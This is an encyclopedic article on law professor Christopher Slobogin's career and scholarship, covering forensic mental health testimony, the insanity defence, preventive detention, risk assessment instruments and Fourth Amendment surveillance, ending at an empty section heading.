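# Christopher Slobogin: from mental health law to risk algorithms in criminal justice

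## Education, legal practice and university posts

Christopher Slobogin is an American law professor who writes about mental disability in criminal law, police surveillance and sentencing. He holds the Milton R. Underwood Chair in Law at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, and directs the law school's Criminal Justice Program. His first field was mental health law. Courts in that field often have to decide whether someone with a mental disorder is going to hurt people, and for a long time their main evidence was a psychiatrist's opinion. Since 1980 Slobogin has studied how far courts should trust such opinions, and the question eventually led him to risk algorithms. Judges, parole boards and police officers forecast behaviour with or without statistical tools, and he noted in *Principles of Risk Assessment* (2018) that these tools have a better reputation for accuracy than "seat-of-the-pants"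 forecasts. Vanderbilt Law School's *Can a Return to Preventive Justice Reduce the U.S. Incarceration Rate?*, a summary of one chapter of his 2025 book, reports that he thinks the science of risk has improved enough since the 1970s for sentences to depend on it again, and that prison populations should fall as a result.

### Virginia, 1977–1982

Slobogin graduated from Princeton in 1973, then earned a J.D. in 1977 and an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in 1979, both from the University of Virginia. According to his curriculum vitae of early 2024, he directed the legal aid society at Western State Hospital, a psychiatric hospital in Virginia, from September 1977 to August 1978 and represented patients there.

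One route into such a hospital is civil commitment, a court order that keeps a person in psychiatric care against their will and without a criminal conviction. Besides a diagnosis, the state normally has to show that the disorder leaves the person unable to look after themselves or makes them dangerous. Dangerousness is the legal finding that a person is likely enough to do serious harm to justify restricting their liberty. A doctor can estimate how likely the harm is, but whether that is likely enough is a legal question.

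After his LL.M., from September 1979 to August 1980, Slobogin was legal director of a forensic psychiatry clinic, where he coordinated evaluations. In a forensic evaluation, a psychiatrist or psychologist examines someone to answer a question for a court. In criminal cases, the question is most often about competence or insanity.

A defendant is competent to stand trial if, at the time of the trial, he understands the charges and the proceedings and can work with his lawyer. If he isn't competent, the trial stops, usually while the state tries to treat him. The insanity defence concerns his mental state at the time of the crime. Most American versions excuse a defendant whose mental disorder kept him from understanding what he was doing or that it was wrong, and some also excuse a defendant who could not control himself. Someone who was psychotic on the night of a killing may recover on medication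 before the trial, and would then be competent to stand trial but could still raise an insanity defence.

Defendants who succeed with the insanity defence seldom go home. A jury accepted it for John Hinckley, who had tried to assassinate President Ronald Reagan in 1981, and the court committed him to a mental hospital. He was still there almost two decades later, though he was allowed supervised outings to malls and bookstores. The University of Florida's *UF Professor Of Law, Psychiatry* (2000) used his case to explain Slobogin's plan for replacing the defence.

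In 1980 Slobogin published his first long article on what clinicians can contribute in court, "The Case for Informed Speculation" (its subtitle), with Richard Bonnie, a law professor at Virginia. The evidence at issue included clinical prediction, in which an evaluator uses experience and judgment to forecast a person's behaviour. A psychiatrist interviews the patient, reads the file, considers similar patients and gives an opinion. Another psychiatrist may weigh the same file differently, and neither may know how often such opinions have proved right.

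Slobogin directed the Virginia Forensic Evaluation Training and Research Center from September 1980 to August 1982. The center trained the clinicians who examine defendants, and he helped to set up the state's outpatient evaluation system, which allows defendants to be examined without being admitted to hospital. He also sat on Virginia's task force on the insanity defence in 1981–82 and drafted the part of the Virginia Code, beginning at section 19.2-169.1, that sets out how the state's courts order evaluations of defendants, starting with competence. This is the clearest case of his drafting for public bodies becoming binding law, as most of his later work for them took the form of recommendations.

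### Florida, 1982–2008

Slobogin joined the University of Florida's law faculty in September 1982 as an assistant professor and became a full professor in March 1987. He held the Stephen C. O'Connell Chair from August 1998 until he left in July 2008. The psychiatry department made him an affiliate professor in 1995. He also continued to teach every year in courses for Florida's forensic evaluators, and his curriculum vitae still lists such a course for December 2023. His visiting posts included a Fulbright in Kyiv in late 1987 and a year at Stanford in 2006–07.

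Much of his writing in these years dealt with prediction. "Dangerousness and Expertise" came out in 1984, and he returned to the subject under nearly the same title in 2006. The alternative to clinical prediction in this literature is actuarial prediction, which scores a person on fixed factors and reports how often people with similar scores offended. For example, a scale might give points for youth, past convictions and missed court dates. If 30 of every 100 people in the original sample who scored six points offended again, the next person with six points gets an estimate of 30 per cent, whatever the examiner thinks of him in the interview. The method is attractive because its error rate can be checked, but the estimate describes a group, while a court has to decide about one person. Slobogin later wrote about applying group findings to individuals in a 2014 article on scientific testimony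 with David Faigman, a law professor, and John Monahan, a psychologist.

Slobogin began working on national policy through the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for American lawyers, which publishes criminal justice standards that courts and legislatures can adopt or ignore. A task force decides what each set of standards should contain, and its reporter writes much of the text and commentary. From August 1983 to October 1985, Slobogin was reporter for the task force on "non-responsibility for crime", meaning the insanity defence and related doctrines. Hinckley's acquittal had set off a national argument about the defence. The ABA published Slobogin's commentary in 1987.

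His second reportership, for the ABA's task force on law enforcement and technology from March 1995 to October 1999, was outside mental health law. In 1999 the association published its standards on "technologically-assisted physical surveillance" with his commentary. The constitutional rule behind that work is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and permits warrants only "upon probable cause" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Probable cause means, roughly, good reason to believe that a search of a particular person, place or thing will turn up evidence of crime.

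In his 2026 Bloomberg Law article *Geofencing Case Shows Surveillance Tech Should Be Closely Tracked*, Slobogin explains that police conduct counts as a search when it infringes a person's "reasonable expectations of privacy". If a court decides that a new technique does not infringe them, the Fourth Amendment does not apply, and the Constitution does not require police to justify using it.

The third ABA project dealt with mental disability and the death penalty. Slobogin worked on it from January 2004 to August 2006 and, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Christopher Slobogin appointed to Milton Underwood Chair in Law*, helped draft standards that the ABA, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association all adopted. His title differs between sources. The American Law Institute's member profile, *Christopher Slobogin*, lists him as reporter for this task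 force as well as the other two. His curriculum vitae lists him as member and chair, but it includes the commentary he wrote among his works as a reporter, so the difference is probably only in wording. Over almost the same period, he chaired the Florida team in an ABA project that assessed how individual states run capital punishment.

### Vanderbilt, from 2008

Slobogin moved to Vanderbilt in July 2008. He received a secondary appointment in psychiatry in February 2009 and the Underwood chair in October 2009. In his inaugural lecture, he asked whether technology had made the Fourth Amendment irrelevant. He dates his directorship of the Criminal Justice Program from September 2008, but university biographies, such as Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Christopher Slobogin, JD*, give 2009. He has kept both posts. Vanderbilt Law School's *Who We Are* lists him as the program's director,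 and Bloomberg Law gave the Underwood chair as his position in April 2026. The Policing Project's *Christopher Slobogin* also lists him as a senior technology fellow at that organisation, which works on the regulation of police.

He continued to work on both mental health and policing. From July 2012 to August 2016 he chaired the ABA task force that revised the association's mental health standards for criminal cases, for which he had written commentary in the 1980s. From January 2015 to May 2022 he was an associate reporter for the policing principles of the American Law Institute, a private society of judges, practising lawyers and professors that drafts model rules. He wrote the commentary on searches without suspicion of a particular person and on police databases, and the institute adopted both parts in May 2021. Like the ABA's standards, the principles are not binding unless a court,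 legislature or police department adopts them.

In 2016 two organisations of psychologists and law scholars gave Slobogin awards for distinguished contributions. He counts about 20 recipients of the American Psychology-Law Society's award in 35 years, with only two other lawyers among them, one of them the Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun. He lists the second award as coming from the American Academy of Forensic Psychology, but Vanderbilt Law School's *Christopher Slobogin honored with Vanderbilt University's 2020 Harvie Branscomb Distinguished Professor Award* attributes it to the American Board of Forensic Psychology and adds that no other law professor had won both. The awards are good evidence of his standing among forensic evaluators.

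Legal scholars cite him heavily too. A ranking by the law professor Brian Leiter put him fourth among criminal law and procedure professors for 2015–2020. Counts of how often judges cite him are less reliable. His curriculum vitae listed more than 100 judicial decisions as of January 2021, but Vanderbilt Law School had put the figure above 200 the year before. Palo Alto University's *Christopher Slobogin, J.D., LLM*, a later biography, also gives a figure of more than 200, including five US Supreme Court decisions. A citation does not necessarily indicate agreement, and may be only a footnote.

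### Money and advice on risk assessment

Around 2019 Slobogin's institutional work turned towards risk assessment instruments, which are structured tools, usually derived from statistics, for estimating the risk that a person will reoffend. He joined an ABA task force on risk assessment in April 2019 and, in March 2020, a working group on guidelines for such tools at the Council of State Governments, an association that serves state officials. From May 2019 to May 2020 he was principal investigator on a study of risk assessment and risk management in criminal justice, with $300,000 from the Koch Foundation. He has also been one of the lead investigators on a genetic privacy project that received $8 million over eight years from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency.

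In April 2020 Slobogin joined the research advisory board of Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy. Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to APPR, an organisation that helps courts and counties reform pretrial practice. Staff use criminal history and court records to score a defendant after arrest, and the judge sees the result when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial. According to Washington Courts (2015), the PSA was developed from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions and estimates the risk that a released defendant will commit a new crime, commit violence or fail to return to court. Multnomah County, Oregon, says one reason for using such tools is that they help judges treat similar defendants alike.

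By July 2018, more than 600 jurisdictions had expressed interest in the PSA, and the foundation was making its supporting materials available to all of them (Arnold Ventures, 2018). The instrument was therefore well established before Slobogin joined the board, and his curriculum vitae lists no role in designing it.

Both connections are relevant to his later defence of algorithms. One foundation paid for research on the kind of tool he recommends, and the other built one. But they are a poor explanation for his views, because he had been publishing on predictions of violence for 35 years before the Koch money arrived, and *Principles of Risk Assessment* appeared the year before it. The grant and the board seat are better understood as support for a position he already held.

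### Books

Slobogin's main books, leaving aside casebooks and treatises for students and practitioners, are:

- 1985: *Community Mental Health Centers and the Courts*, with Gary Melton and Lois Weithorn
- 2006: *Minding Justice*
- 2007: *Proving the Unprovable*
- 2007: *Privacy at Risk*
- 2011: *Juveniles at Risk*, with Mark Fondacaro
- 2018: *Psychological Evaluations for the Courts*, fourth edition, with Gary Melton and colleagues (the first edition won a book award in 1988)
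- 2021: *Just Algorithms*
- 2022: *Virtual Searches*
- 2025: *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice*

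## Mental disability, insanity and predictions of dangerousness

### Informed speculation and the Barefoot case

In the late 1970s many legal scholars attacked the role of psychiatrists and psychologists in criminal trials. Most doubted that clinicians could tell which offenders were dangerous. Some also doubted that a clinician could determine, months later, how a disorder had affected a defendant at the time of the crime. In *The Role of Mental Health Professionals in the Criminal Process*, Slobogin and Bonnie (1980) defended testimony about past mental states. They argued that the criminal law is itself imprecise about these states. If guilt depends on what a defendant believed or intended, jurors have to speculate anyway, and a qualified clinician can help them judge whether the defendant's account is plausible. Slobogin and Bonnie wanted reform to focus on quality, with lawyers and clinicians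 agreeing on who may testify and what a proper evaluation includes.

This "informed speculation" mainly helps defendants, while predictions of dangerousness more often help the state. A mistaken prediction can keep a person locked up for years or lead to his execution.

Thomas Barefoot killed a Texas police officer, and a jury convicted him of capital murder. Before it could sentence him to death, the jury had to find "a probability" that he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Two psychiatrists who had not examined him testified for the state. The prosecutor asked them about a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history, and one put the chance of further violence at 100 per cent.

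When the case reached the Supreme Court, the American Psychiatric Association submitted a brief against this kind of testimony. Its best estimate was that of every three people psychiatrists predicted would be violent in the long term, two would not be. The majority in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) still allowed the testimony. It reasoned that judges and parole boards predict behaviour every day, and that a jury should have "all possible relevant information" about the person it is sentencing. The defence could cross-examine the psychiatrists and call its own. Texas executed Barefoot in October 1984.

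### Who may offer a prediction

Slobogin (1984), in *Dangerousness and Expertise*, proposed a middle course between the Court's position and the complete ban that many commentators wanted. He called it the "defendant-first" approach. His later name for it is the "subject-first" rule, since it also covers people facing civil commitment. In its developed form, it works like this:

1. The state has to prove risk with actuarial predictions, or with structured clinical methods that researchers have tested in the same way. The statistics must suit both the person and the kind of harm at issue.
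2. If no suitable statistics exist, the judge may let the state rely on the person's past antisocial conduct, or may rule that it has failed to prove its case. The state can't fill the gap with a clinical prediction.
3. The defence may reply with actuarial evidence, clinical evidence or both. If it offers no clinical prediction, the judge keeps such predictions out altogether, even when a clinician is testifying about something else.
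4. If the defence does call a clinician to predict behaviour, the state may call one in response. The defence expert testifies first so that the judge can decide how far the state's reply may go.

American courts already treat character evidence in much the same way. A prosecutor generally can't introduce a defendant's past misdeeds to show bad character unless the defence has first presented evidence of good character.

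In *Dangerousness and Expertise Redux*, Slobogin (2006) accepts that clinical and actuarial predictions both do better than chance and therefore meet the minimum standard for expert evidence. He would still let only the defence use clinical predictions, because he is concerned about prejudice, meaning the danger that jurors will give evidence more weight than it deserves. A jury that has just convicted someone of murder already expects him to be dangerous, so it will probably be too quick to believe a doctor who agrees. A defence expert has to argue against that expectation, and may also know of factors that lower this person's risk but that an actuarial scale leaves out.

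Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, adds that clinical testimony sways judges and juries more than statistics do, and that even strong cross-examination does little to weaken its influence. This is the most important factual claim behind the rule, but the research on it is fairly thin. Slobogin drew on three studies in his 2007 book and added one more in the 2011 article.

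The 1984 article also gave constitutional reasons, including the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. A clinician who interviews a defendant for the state may turn the defendant's own words into evidence against him. The article's practical reason was that prosecutors who can't rely on clinicians have an incentive to pay for better statistics.

Under this rule neither psychiatrist could have testified against Barefoot unless his lawyers had first called a clinician to predict his behaviour. The prosecutor would have needed actuarial evidence or relevant past conduct. Barefoot's earlier convictions were for nonviolent drug and firearms offences, so apart from the murder the state would have had much less to show the jury.

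### Evidence about past mental states

*Proving the Unprovable* (2007) covers predictions of dangerousness and the older question of what a defendant was thinking. Its background is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether anyone had tested the basis of an expert's opinion. Ideally, the expert can also give an error rate.

Researchers can test predictions of dangerousness by following released prisoners and counting how many offend again, but they can't observe whether a man knew that his act was wrong when he committed it. Slobogin (2008), in *Experts, Mental States, and Acts*, points out that the man himself may not know, especially if his thoughts were confused at the time. Everyone who questions him later adds their own interpretation, and researchers can't ethically recreate the conditions of a killing.

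Clark, the defendant in *Clark v. Arizona* (2006), had paranoid schizophrenia and shot a police officer. The charge required that he knowingly killed a police officer, but the defence said he may have thought the officer was an alien. The Supreme Court allowed Arizona to exclude expert evidence on that point as speculative. Slobogin thinks the decision was wrong. An expert can describe what Clark said and did, identify symptoms and make a diagnosis, all with fairly good reliability. The science doesn't extend to explaining how the illness affected Clark's thinking during the shooting. Slobogin would still let the expert offer that explanation, but not tell the jury whether Clark was legally insane.

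He justifies the exception by necessity, since no better evidence is available, and by what he calls the "right to voice", a defendant's constitutional right to tell his story as effectively as he can. He also thinks mistakes are less serious here, because someone who wrongly succeeds with an insanity defence usually goes to a mental hospital, whereas someone who wrongly persuades a jury that he didn't commit the act goes free.

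Slobogin would still require the expert's evaluation to have "generally accepted content validity", meaning that it covers the factors that experienced people in the field consider important in that type of case. Suppose a veteran charged with murder says that post-traumatic stress made him insane. A psychologist who applied the diagnostic criteria, consulted outside sources and checked for faking could testify without giving an error rate for the final opinion, but one who did none of this could not testify.

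Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, objected that adopting this standard meant giving up on accuracy too early. He argued that psychologists had become much better at detecting faked symptoms, so they might learn to test other claims about mental states. Slobogin agreed that experts should use those methods but replied that faking is seldom the real dispute. Arizona accepted that Clark was seriously ill but disputed whether he knew he was shooting a policeman. Imwinkelried's examples don't solve that problem. Still, a checklist can only make an evaluation thorough, and two thorough experts may disagree with no way to tell who is right.

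### The integrationist test

Experts might have an easier task if the legal question were narrower, and Slobogin has proposed a narrower one. The usual insanity test, whether the defendant knew what he was doing and that it was wrong, goes back to the English case of Daniel M'Naghten in 1843. Many American states later adopted a broader test from the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which covers people who lack "substantial capacity" to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to control it. After Hinckley's acquittal, the federal government and several states narrowed their tests again.

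*An End to Insanity* (Slobogin, 2000) proposes abolishing insanity as a separate defence. Its integrationist test would instead apply the general criminal defences, judged by what the defendant believed. A mentally ill defendant would be excused if he believed in circumstances that would justify the act if they were real, as in self-defence, or if he believed that someone was forcing him to act by a threat serious enough to count as duress. He would also be excused if he lacked mens rea, the mental state that the crime requires, for example because he thought he was shooting the devil and not a person.

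For example, a man with paranoid schizophrenia might believe that his neighbour is a hired killer. When the neighbour reaches into his coat for his keys, the man thinks he sees a gun and shoots him dead. Under the M'Naghten test, the jury decides whether the man had a mental disease and, if so, whether it kept him from knowing that the shooting was wrong. He knew he was shooting a person but thought he was saving his own life, so the jury will probably find him insane. Under Slobogin's test, the jury treats the gun as real and applies the law of self-defence. The man is not guilty because he believed that he was about to die and had no other way out, and his diagnosis matters only as evidence that he really believed this.

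Suppose instead that he kills the neighbour because of a delusion that the neighbour is spreading lies about him. The Model Penal Code's test might still excuse him, if his illness left him unable to appreciate that revenge was wrong. Slobogin's test would not, because the law does not allow killing over slander even when the slander is real. If he thought the neighbour would kill him next month, the result would depend on whether he believed he could prevent it another way, such as by calling the police. A belief that would not support a full claim of self-defence might still reduce murder to manslaughter.

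Slobogin (2003) explains in *The Integrationist Alternative to the Insanity Defense* that the integrationist test is very close to a little-known part of the M'Naghten ruling. The judges said that a person with a "partial delusion" should be treated as if the delusion were true, and they used almost the same pair of examples. M'Naghten might have a defence under the integrationist test, because he feared assassination and had asked the police for help several times without success. Hinckley would have no defence, because he thought that shooting Reagan would unite him with the actress Jodie Foster, which would not justify an assassination however ill he was.

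The proposal depends on courts judging every defendant by what they actually believed. Many states allow self-defence only when the belief was also reasonable, a standard a delusion can hardly meet. Slobogin admits he is making "a big assumption" about the rest of the criminal law.

### Bonnie's objection

Slobogin objects to the broader insanity tests mainly because, applied honestly, they would excuse far too many people. He cites a study of men who were abused as children and had low levels of an enzyme that affects brain chemistry. By his account, 85 per cent of them had committed crimes against people by the age of 26. He still wouldn't excuse them, because every crime has causes and an act can have causes without being compelled. He also doesn't think experts can tell an irresistible impulse from one that the person didn't resist. Measures of impulsivity often don't correlate with one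 another.

Bonnie, his co-author from 1980, disagreed with Slobogin at a conference in Texas in 2003. The subject was Andrea Yates, who had drowned her five children in a bath. A jury had convicted her of murder despite strong evidence of long-standing mental illness. Bonnie defended a test of whether the defendant could appreciate that the act was wrong, but limited it to severe disorders such as psychosis. He argued that in these illnesses a disease process outside the person's control produces experiences unlike ordinary ones, and that this is a reason to excuse someone even if their delusion doesn't resemble self-defence.

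Slobogin replied that Bonnie's description also fits psychopaths, whom hardly anyone wants to acquit. In one study, a control group reacted physically to hearing the word "murder", but psychopaths did not. Psychopathy may also be inherited, and it responds to treatment much less well than psychosis. Even a test confined to psychosis might excuse Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had schizophrenia and posted bombs to people connected with technology. He knew that killing was illegal but thought he was saving the world from technology.

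This reply shows that Bonnie's boundary is hard to draw, but it does less to show that Slobogin's own boundary is fair. Two men may be equally ill and out of touch with reality, yet one goes free because he imagined a gun while the other goes to prison because he imagined a love affair. Slobogin accepts this result because he thinks nobody can prove that irrational people are less able to act for good reasons, but his critics could say that nobody has proved the opposite either.

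In *A Defense of the Integrationist Test* (2009), Slobogin returned to the argument with Bonnie, the law professor Stephen Morse and four other critics. Morse and Bonnie argued in *Abolition of the Insanity Defense Violates Due Process* (2013) that a state can't make up for abolishing the defence by letting defendants deny mens rea or by considering mental disorder at sentencing. Slobogin partly agrees. A defence limited to mens rea would not have helped Yates, who meant to kill her children. Slobogin thought she should have been excused under either M'Naghten or his own test, and a second jury did find her insane.

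### When the state may confine someone for prevention

*Minding Justice* (2006) combines the integrationist test with a theory of preventive confinement. The Death Penalty Information Center notes that the book also calls for a ban on executing people with mental disability. The theory of confinement first appeared in Slobogin (2003), *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness*, which considers four objections to preventive detention: that predictions are unreliable, that detention is punishment under another name, that its legal grounds are too vague, and that it dehumanises people. Slobogin concludes that these objections justify limiting preventive detention but not banning it.

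Slobogin finds most of the limits in *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972). Indiana had charged Theon Jackson with two robberies totaling nine dollars. He was deaf, could not speak and had an intellectual disability, so a court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him until he became competent. That was unlikely ever to happen, so he could have spent his life in an institution without a trial. The Supreme Court ruled that the nature and length of a commitment must "bear some reasonable relation to the purpose" behind it.

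Slobogin applies this rule to all preventive confinement. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the state must use the least restrictive means that works, so it can't lock someone up when outpatient care or an ankle bracelet would protect the public just as well. The length of confinement must also fit the purpose, so the state must offer treatment to anyone who is willing to have it and whom it would help to get out sooner. Finally, a small risk can't justify a long confinement. Under this rule, called risk proportionality, a longer or harsher preventive restriction requires stronger proof of risk, which covers both how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

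Slobogin suggests numbers for how probable the danger must be. His scale starts at the "reasonable suspicion" police need to stop someone briefly in the street, which federal judges in one survey put at a probability of about 20 to 30 per cent. Preventive imprisonment might require about 50 per cent, longer confinement more, and a death sentence near certainty. Even then, the state could almost never execute someone to prevent harm, since prison would protect the public just as well.

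Barefoot's sentence easily fails this test. By the association's own estimate, he had about a one-in-three chance of further violence if he was typical of the people psychiatrists called dangerous. Slobogin also points out that Texas required proof beyond reasonable doubt only of "a probability" of violence. A jury could be certain that the risk was below 50 per cent and still find that the standard was met, and the violence could be a simple assault.

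Jackson supports the general idea more than the numbers. The Court required "some reasonable relation", a loose standard, and set no percentages. The scale is Slobogin's own. He also checks it against a "consistency principle", which compares preventive detention with the levels of risk that the criminal law already treats as enough for punishment. The comparison can also cast doubt on existing crimes. *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* suggests that some possession offences, reckless endangerment and vagrancy may exceed the state's power to protect the public.

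### Confining people for what they have not done

The main objection to preventive detention is that it takes away people's liberty for harm they have not caused and might never cause. Slobogin defended such detention against critics in *Criminal Law Conversations* (2009), a collection of debates between legal scholars.

Slobogin would not let the state act on a prediction alone. He gives the example of a psychopath who belongs to a gang committed to defending its territory. Even if experts were almost sure that he would soon be violent, the state could not detain him until he committed a crime or did something that made one imminent. Requiring an act protects people from losing their liberty because of their genes, illness or poverty. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because outside the criminal system the past act is only a precondition for detention, and the reason for it is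 still the predicted harm.

He therefore adds that, outside the criminal justice system, the state may confine only people whom the threat of serious punishment would not deter. He finds support in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court upheld the commitment of a child molester who had finished his prison sentence. The Court indicated that danger alone was not enough and that the person must also have great difficulty controlling himself. Slobogin reasons that criminal law can protect the public from most people by threatening to punish them, but not from someone whom the threat can't influence. He includes in this group people with psychosis who don't realise that they are committing a crime, some people with extreme problems of impulse control, many enemy fighters and people with highly contagious diseases.

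Morse would limit the commitment of sexual offenders to those who are not responsible for their actions. In his view, responsible adults have a right to choose whether to obey the law, and the state must not detain them before they have made that choice. Slobogin answers that governments have always detained enemy soldiers and quarantined the sick, even though both groups can make their own choices. He also denies that autonomy should always outweigh the safety of others.

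The comparison with quarantine shows that most people accept some detention of people who aren't guilty of anything. The comparison is less convincing for offenders, who still have to act to harm anyone, whereas a contagious person endangers others just by being near them. Slobogin's position is also in tension with his case against the insanity defence. He would not excuse people for failing to control their impulses, partly because nobody can measure how strong an impulse is. Yet he would let the state confine some of them after their sentences on the ground that they can't be deterred, which seems no easier to measure. He does insist that the incapacity be extreme, since otherwise the state could use the same reasoning against any repeat offender.

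Even where confinement is permissible in principle, a court needs an estimate of risk that it can compare with the legal threshold. Slobogin cites actuarial instruments that correctly identify about 80 per cent of the people who go on to offend, while wrongly flagging about 30 per cent of those who don't. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 200 will commit a violent crime, such an instrument would flag 160 of the 200, but also 240 of the other 800. Only 40 per cent of the people it flagged would be violent, which falls short of his suggested threshold for imprisonment. If 500 of the 1,000 were going to be violent, about 73 per cent of the people flagged by the same instrument would be violent.

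How a risk instrument defines violence matters as much as how it calculates risk. The well-known Violence Risk Appraisal Guide counted two simple assaults within seven years as violent reoffending, and it was first developed mostly on white Canadians. A high score might help predict a fight some years from now, but a court considering civil commitment has to know whether the person is likely to hurt someone soon. Slobogin's theory therefore requires the state to specify what harm a percentage refers to, over what period, and which group of people it was derived from before using it to confine anyone.

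## Police surveillance and the proportionality principle

### Surveillance that courts do not count as a search

Slobogin's work on surveillance starts from a gap in the Fourth Amendment, which doesn't require police to justify a technique unless the Supreme Court counts it as a search. Two decisions left much of modern surveillance in this gap. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that the amendment doesn't protect a customer's bank records, because by giving the bank the information, the customer took the risk that it would reach the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements.

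Slobogin attacked both decisions in *Privacy at Risk* (2007). Peter Swire's *Proportionality for High-Tech Searches* (2009) quotes Slobogin's complaint that the Court "simply defies reality" when it treats people as voluntarily surrendering information to doctors, banks and phone companies. In the University of Florida's *Government surveillance harms society, UF law professor writes in new book* (2008), Slobogin blamed judges more than the executive branch, saying the courts had "taken the judiciary out of the game".

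Slobogin thought that even a ruling in favour of privacy could provide little protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required a warrant before police could measure the heat of a home with a thermal imager, but only because such devices were not in "general public use". He calls this the "Wal-Mart test", because people lose protection whenever a device becomes cheap. Wal-Mart already sold night-vision binoculars, so police could quite possibly use them to look into a house without a warrant.

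In *Fourth Amendment in 2020*, a 2010 post on the blog Balkinization, Slobogin also rejects calling all of these techniques searches and requiring probable cause for each. He argues that police work would come to a "screeching halt" if officers needed probable cause to watch someone walk down a street or to look at a utility bill. He suspects that even liberal justices refused to call these techniques searches because they feared this result. But the amendment requires only that searches be "reasonable", which allows a standard between probable cause and no justification at all.

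### Matching suspicion to intrusion

Under the proportionality principle, the more intrusive a search is, the stronger the police's justification must be. It resembles the rule of risk proportionality in Slobogin's theory of confinement, with evidence of crime in place of evidence of danger. Orin Kerr (2009), in *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, traces it to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which allowed police to stop a person briefly on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause they need for an arrest. Courts would apply the principle to a new technique in four steps:

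1. They look for clues about what people consider private in existing law, such as the law of property, contract and tort.
2. Where that law is unclear or doesn't cover the technique, they turn to surveys of how intrusive the public thinks it is.
3. They set the justification to match. For a moderately intrusive technique, police might need only a court order stating that the information is relevant to an investigation. For a more intrusive one, they might need probable cause.
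4. If there is time, someone who is not involved in the search reviews the justification beforehand.

Slobogin would enforce these rules mainly through damages. Courts now usually respond to an illegal search by excluding the evidence, so the people who complain to judges about searches are mostly guilty. He thinks this tempts judges to interpret the Fourth Amendment narrowly.

The surveys are the most unusual part of the scheme. Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher published the first in 1993 to test whether the Court's rulings about "reasonable expectations of privacy" match what people actually expect. The rulings often did not, and Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) report in *Katz's Imperfect Circle* that later studies have confirmed the mismatch.

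For *Privacy at Risk*, Slobogin surveyed 190 people called for jury duty in Gainesville, Florida. According to Kerr's review of the book, they imagined the government investigating an innocent person and rated the intrusiveness of each technique from 1 (least) to 100 (most). Searching the foliage in a park averaged 8 and a health and safety inspection of a factory 14. Cameras at national monuments and cameras at places such as government buildings and airports each averaged 20. Respondents considered many kinds of public surveillance and record searches more intrusive than inspections and frisks, which the Court does regulate. This finding is a serious problem for the Court, because its own test refers to expectations that society accepts as reasonable.

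### Time limits

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Supreme Court called this a search because officers had trespassed on the car, but five justices also showed interest in mosaic theory, which holds that scattered facts about a person reveal little, but enough of them together reveal how that person lives. For example, an observer learns little from a woman's single trip to a gynaecologist, but can guess much more if she visits a baby supply store a few weeks later.

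Mosaic theory doesn't tell an officer when to stop and get a warrant. Slobogin (2012), in *Making the Most of US v Jones in a Surveillance Society*, therefore proposed fixed periods:

| Period covered | Watching a person in public | Obtaining records about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Good-faith belief that it will serve a legitimate police purpose | Reasonable suspicion |
| 20 minutes to 48 hours | Reasonable suspicion | Reasonable suspicion |
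| Over 48 hours | Probable cause | Probable cause |

Police would also need probable cause for a person's medical or purchasing history, and for phone or bank records dated more than two days apart. They would still need a warrant to listen to a call.

In *Domestic Surveillance of Public Activities and Transactions with Third Parties*, Slobogin also redefines the two standards. Both require police to show that a search will more likely than not succeed, whereas most lawyers think of reasonable suspicion as a lower probability than probable cause. For probable cause, success means finding contraband or other significant evidence of a crime; for reasonable suspicion, it means finding something that will lead to such evidence. The record of a single card payment may prove nothing about a burglary but show that the suspect was nearby that night, so police could obtain it on reasonable suspicion.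 Detectives often use records to develop probable cause, and can't do so if they need probable cause to see the records.

Slobogin admits that the time limits are arbitrary. He took them from the Court's rules on detention, under which a stop can last about 20 minutes before police need probable cause, and a judge must review an arrest within 48 hours. Police could exploit the limits by ending surveillance after 47 hours, but they would still learn much less than they did in 28 days of following Jones.

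### Kerr, Swire and the reply

Kerr mainly objects that the principle measures the wrong things. In his view, a survey of how intrusive people find a technique doesn't measure their interest in privacy, and the probability of finding evidence doesn't measure the government's interest in it. Police looking for a kidnapped child have a better reason to read phone records than police looking for a stolen bicycle, even if both searches are equally likely to find evidence. Kerr argues that by ignoring such context the method "stacks the deck" against the government. He also finds it needlessly complicated, because judges would have to master opinion research when a Court that wanted more privacy could simply extend the existing rules.

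In 2010 Slobogin replied that proportionality already runs through American law, including several of the Court's Fourth Amendment decisions, and that his framework pays more attention to how police techniques affect people. In *Slobogin on Kerr on Slobogin on the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr thanked him for a careful response but stood by the review. The precedents support requiring different levels of suspicion for different intrusions, but they don't show that surveys are the right way to rank those intrusions. The later time limits better address the complaint about complexity, because an officer can apply them with a watch. But Slobogin borrowed them from the law of detention, so they are based less on public opinion than the original scheme was.

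Swire was much more favourable. He liked the surveys and pointed out that courts already use consumer surveys in trademark cases to decide whether buyers are likely to confuse two products. He also showed where the principle would make a difference. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that border agents could search a traveller's laptop without suspicion, because they had long been able to search luggage that way. Under proportionality, the traveller could argue that copying a hard drive full of medical records, diaries and family photos is far more intrusive than opening a suitcase.

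Swire criticized the book for leaving out too much. It covered criminal investigations, but most wiretap orders came under foreign intelligence law. The government was also issuing more than 30,000 national security letters a year to obtain phone and bank records without a judge's approval. Slobogin had also ignored courts abroad, especially in Europe, that already applied proportionality to cameras, wiretaps and secret files. His later work on mass surveillance does use European law.

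### Surveillance of whole populations

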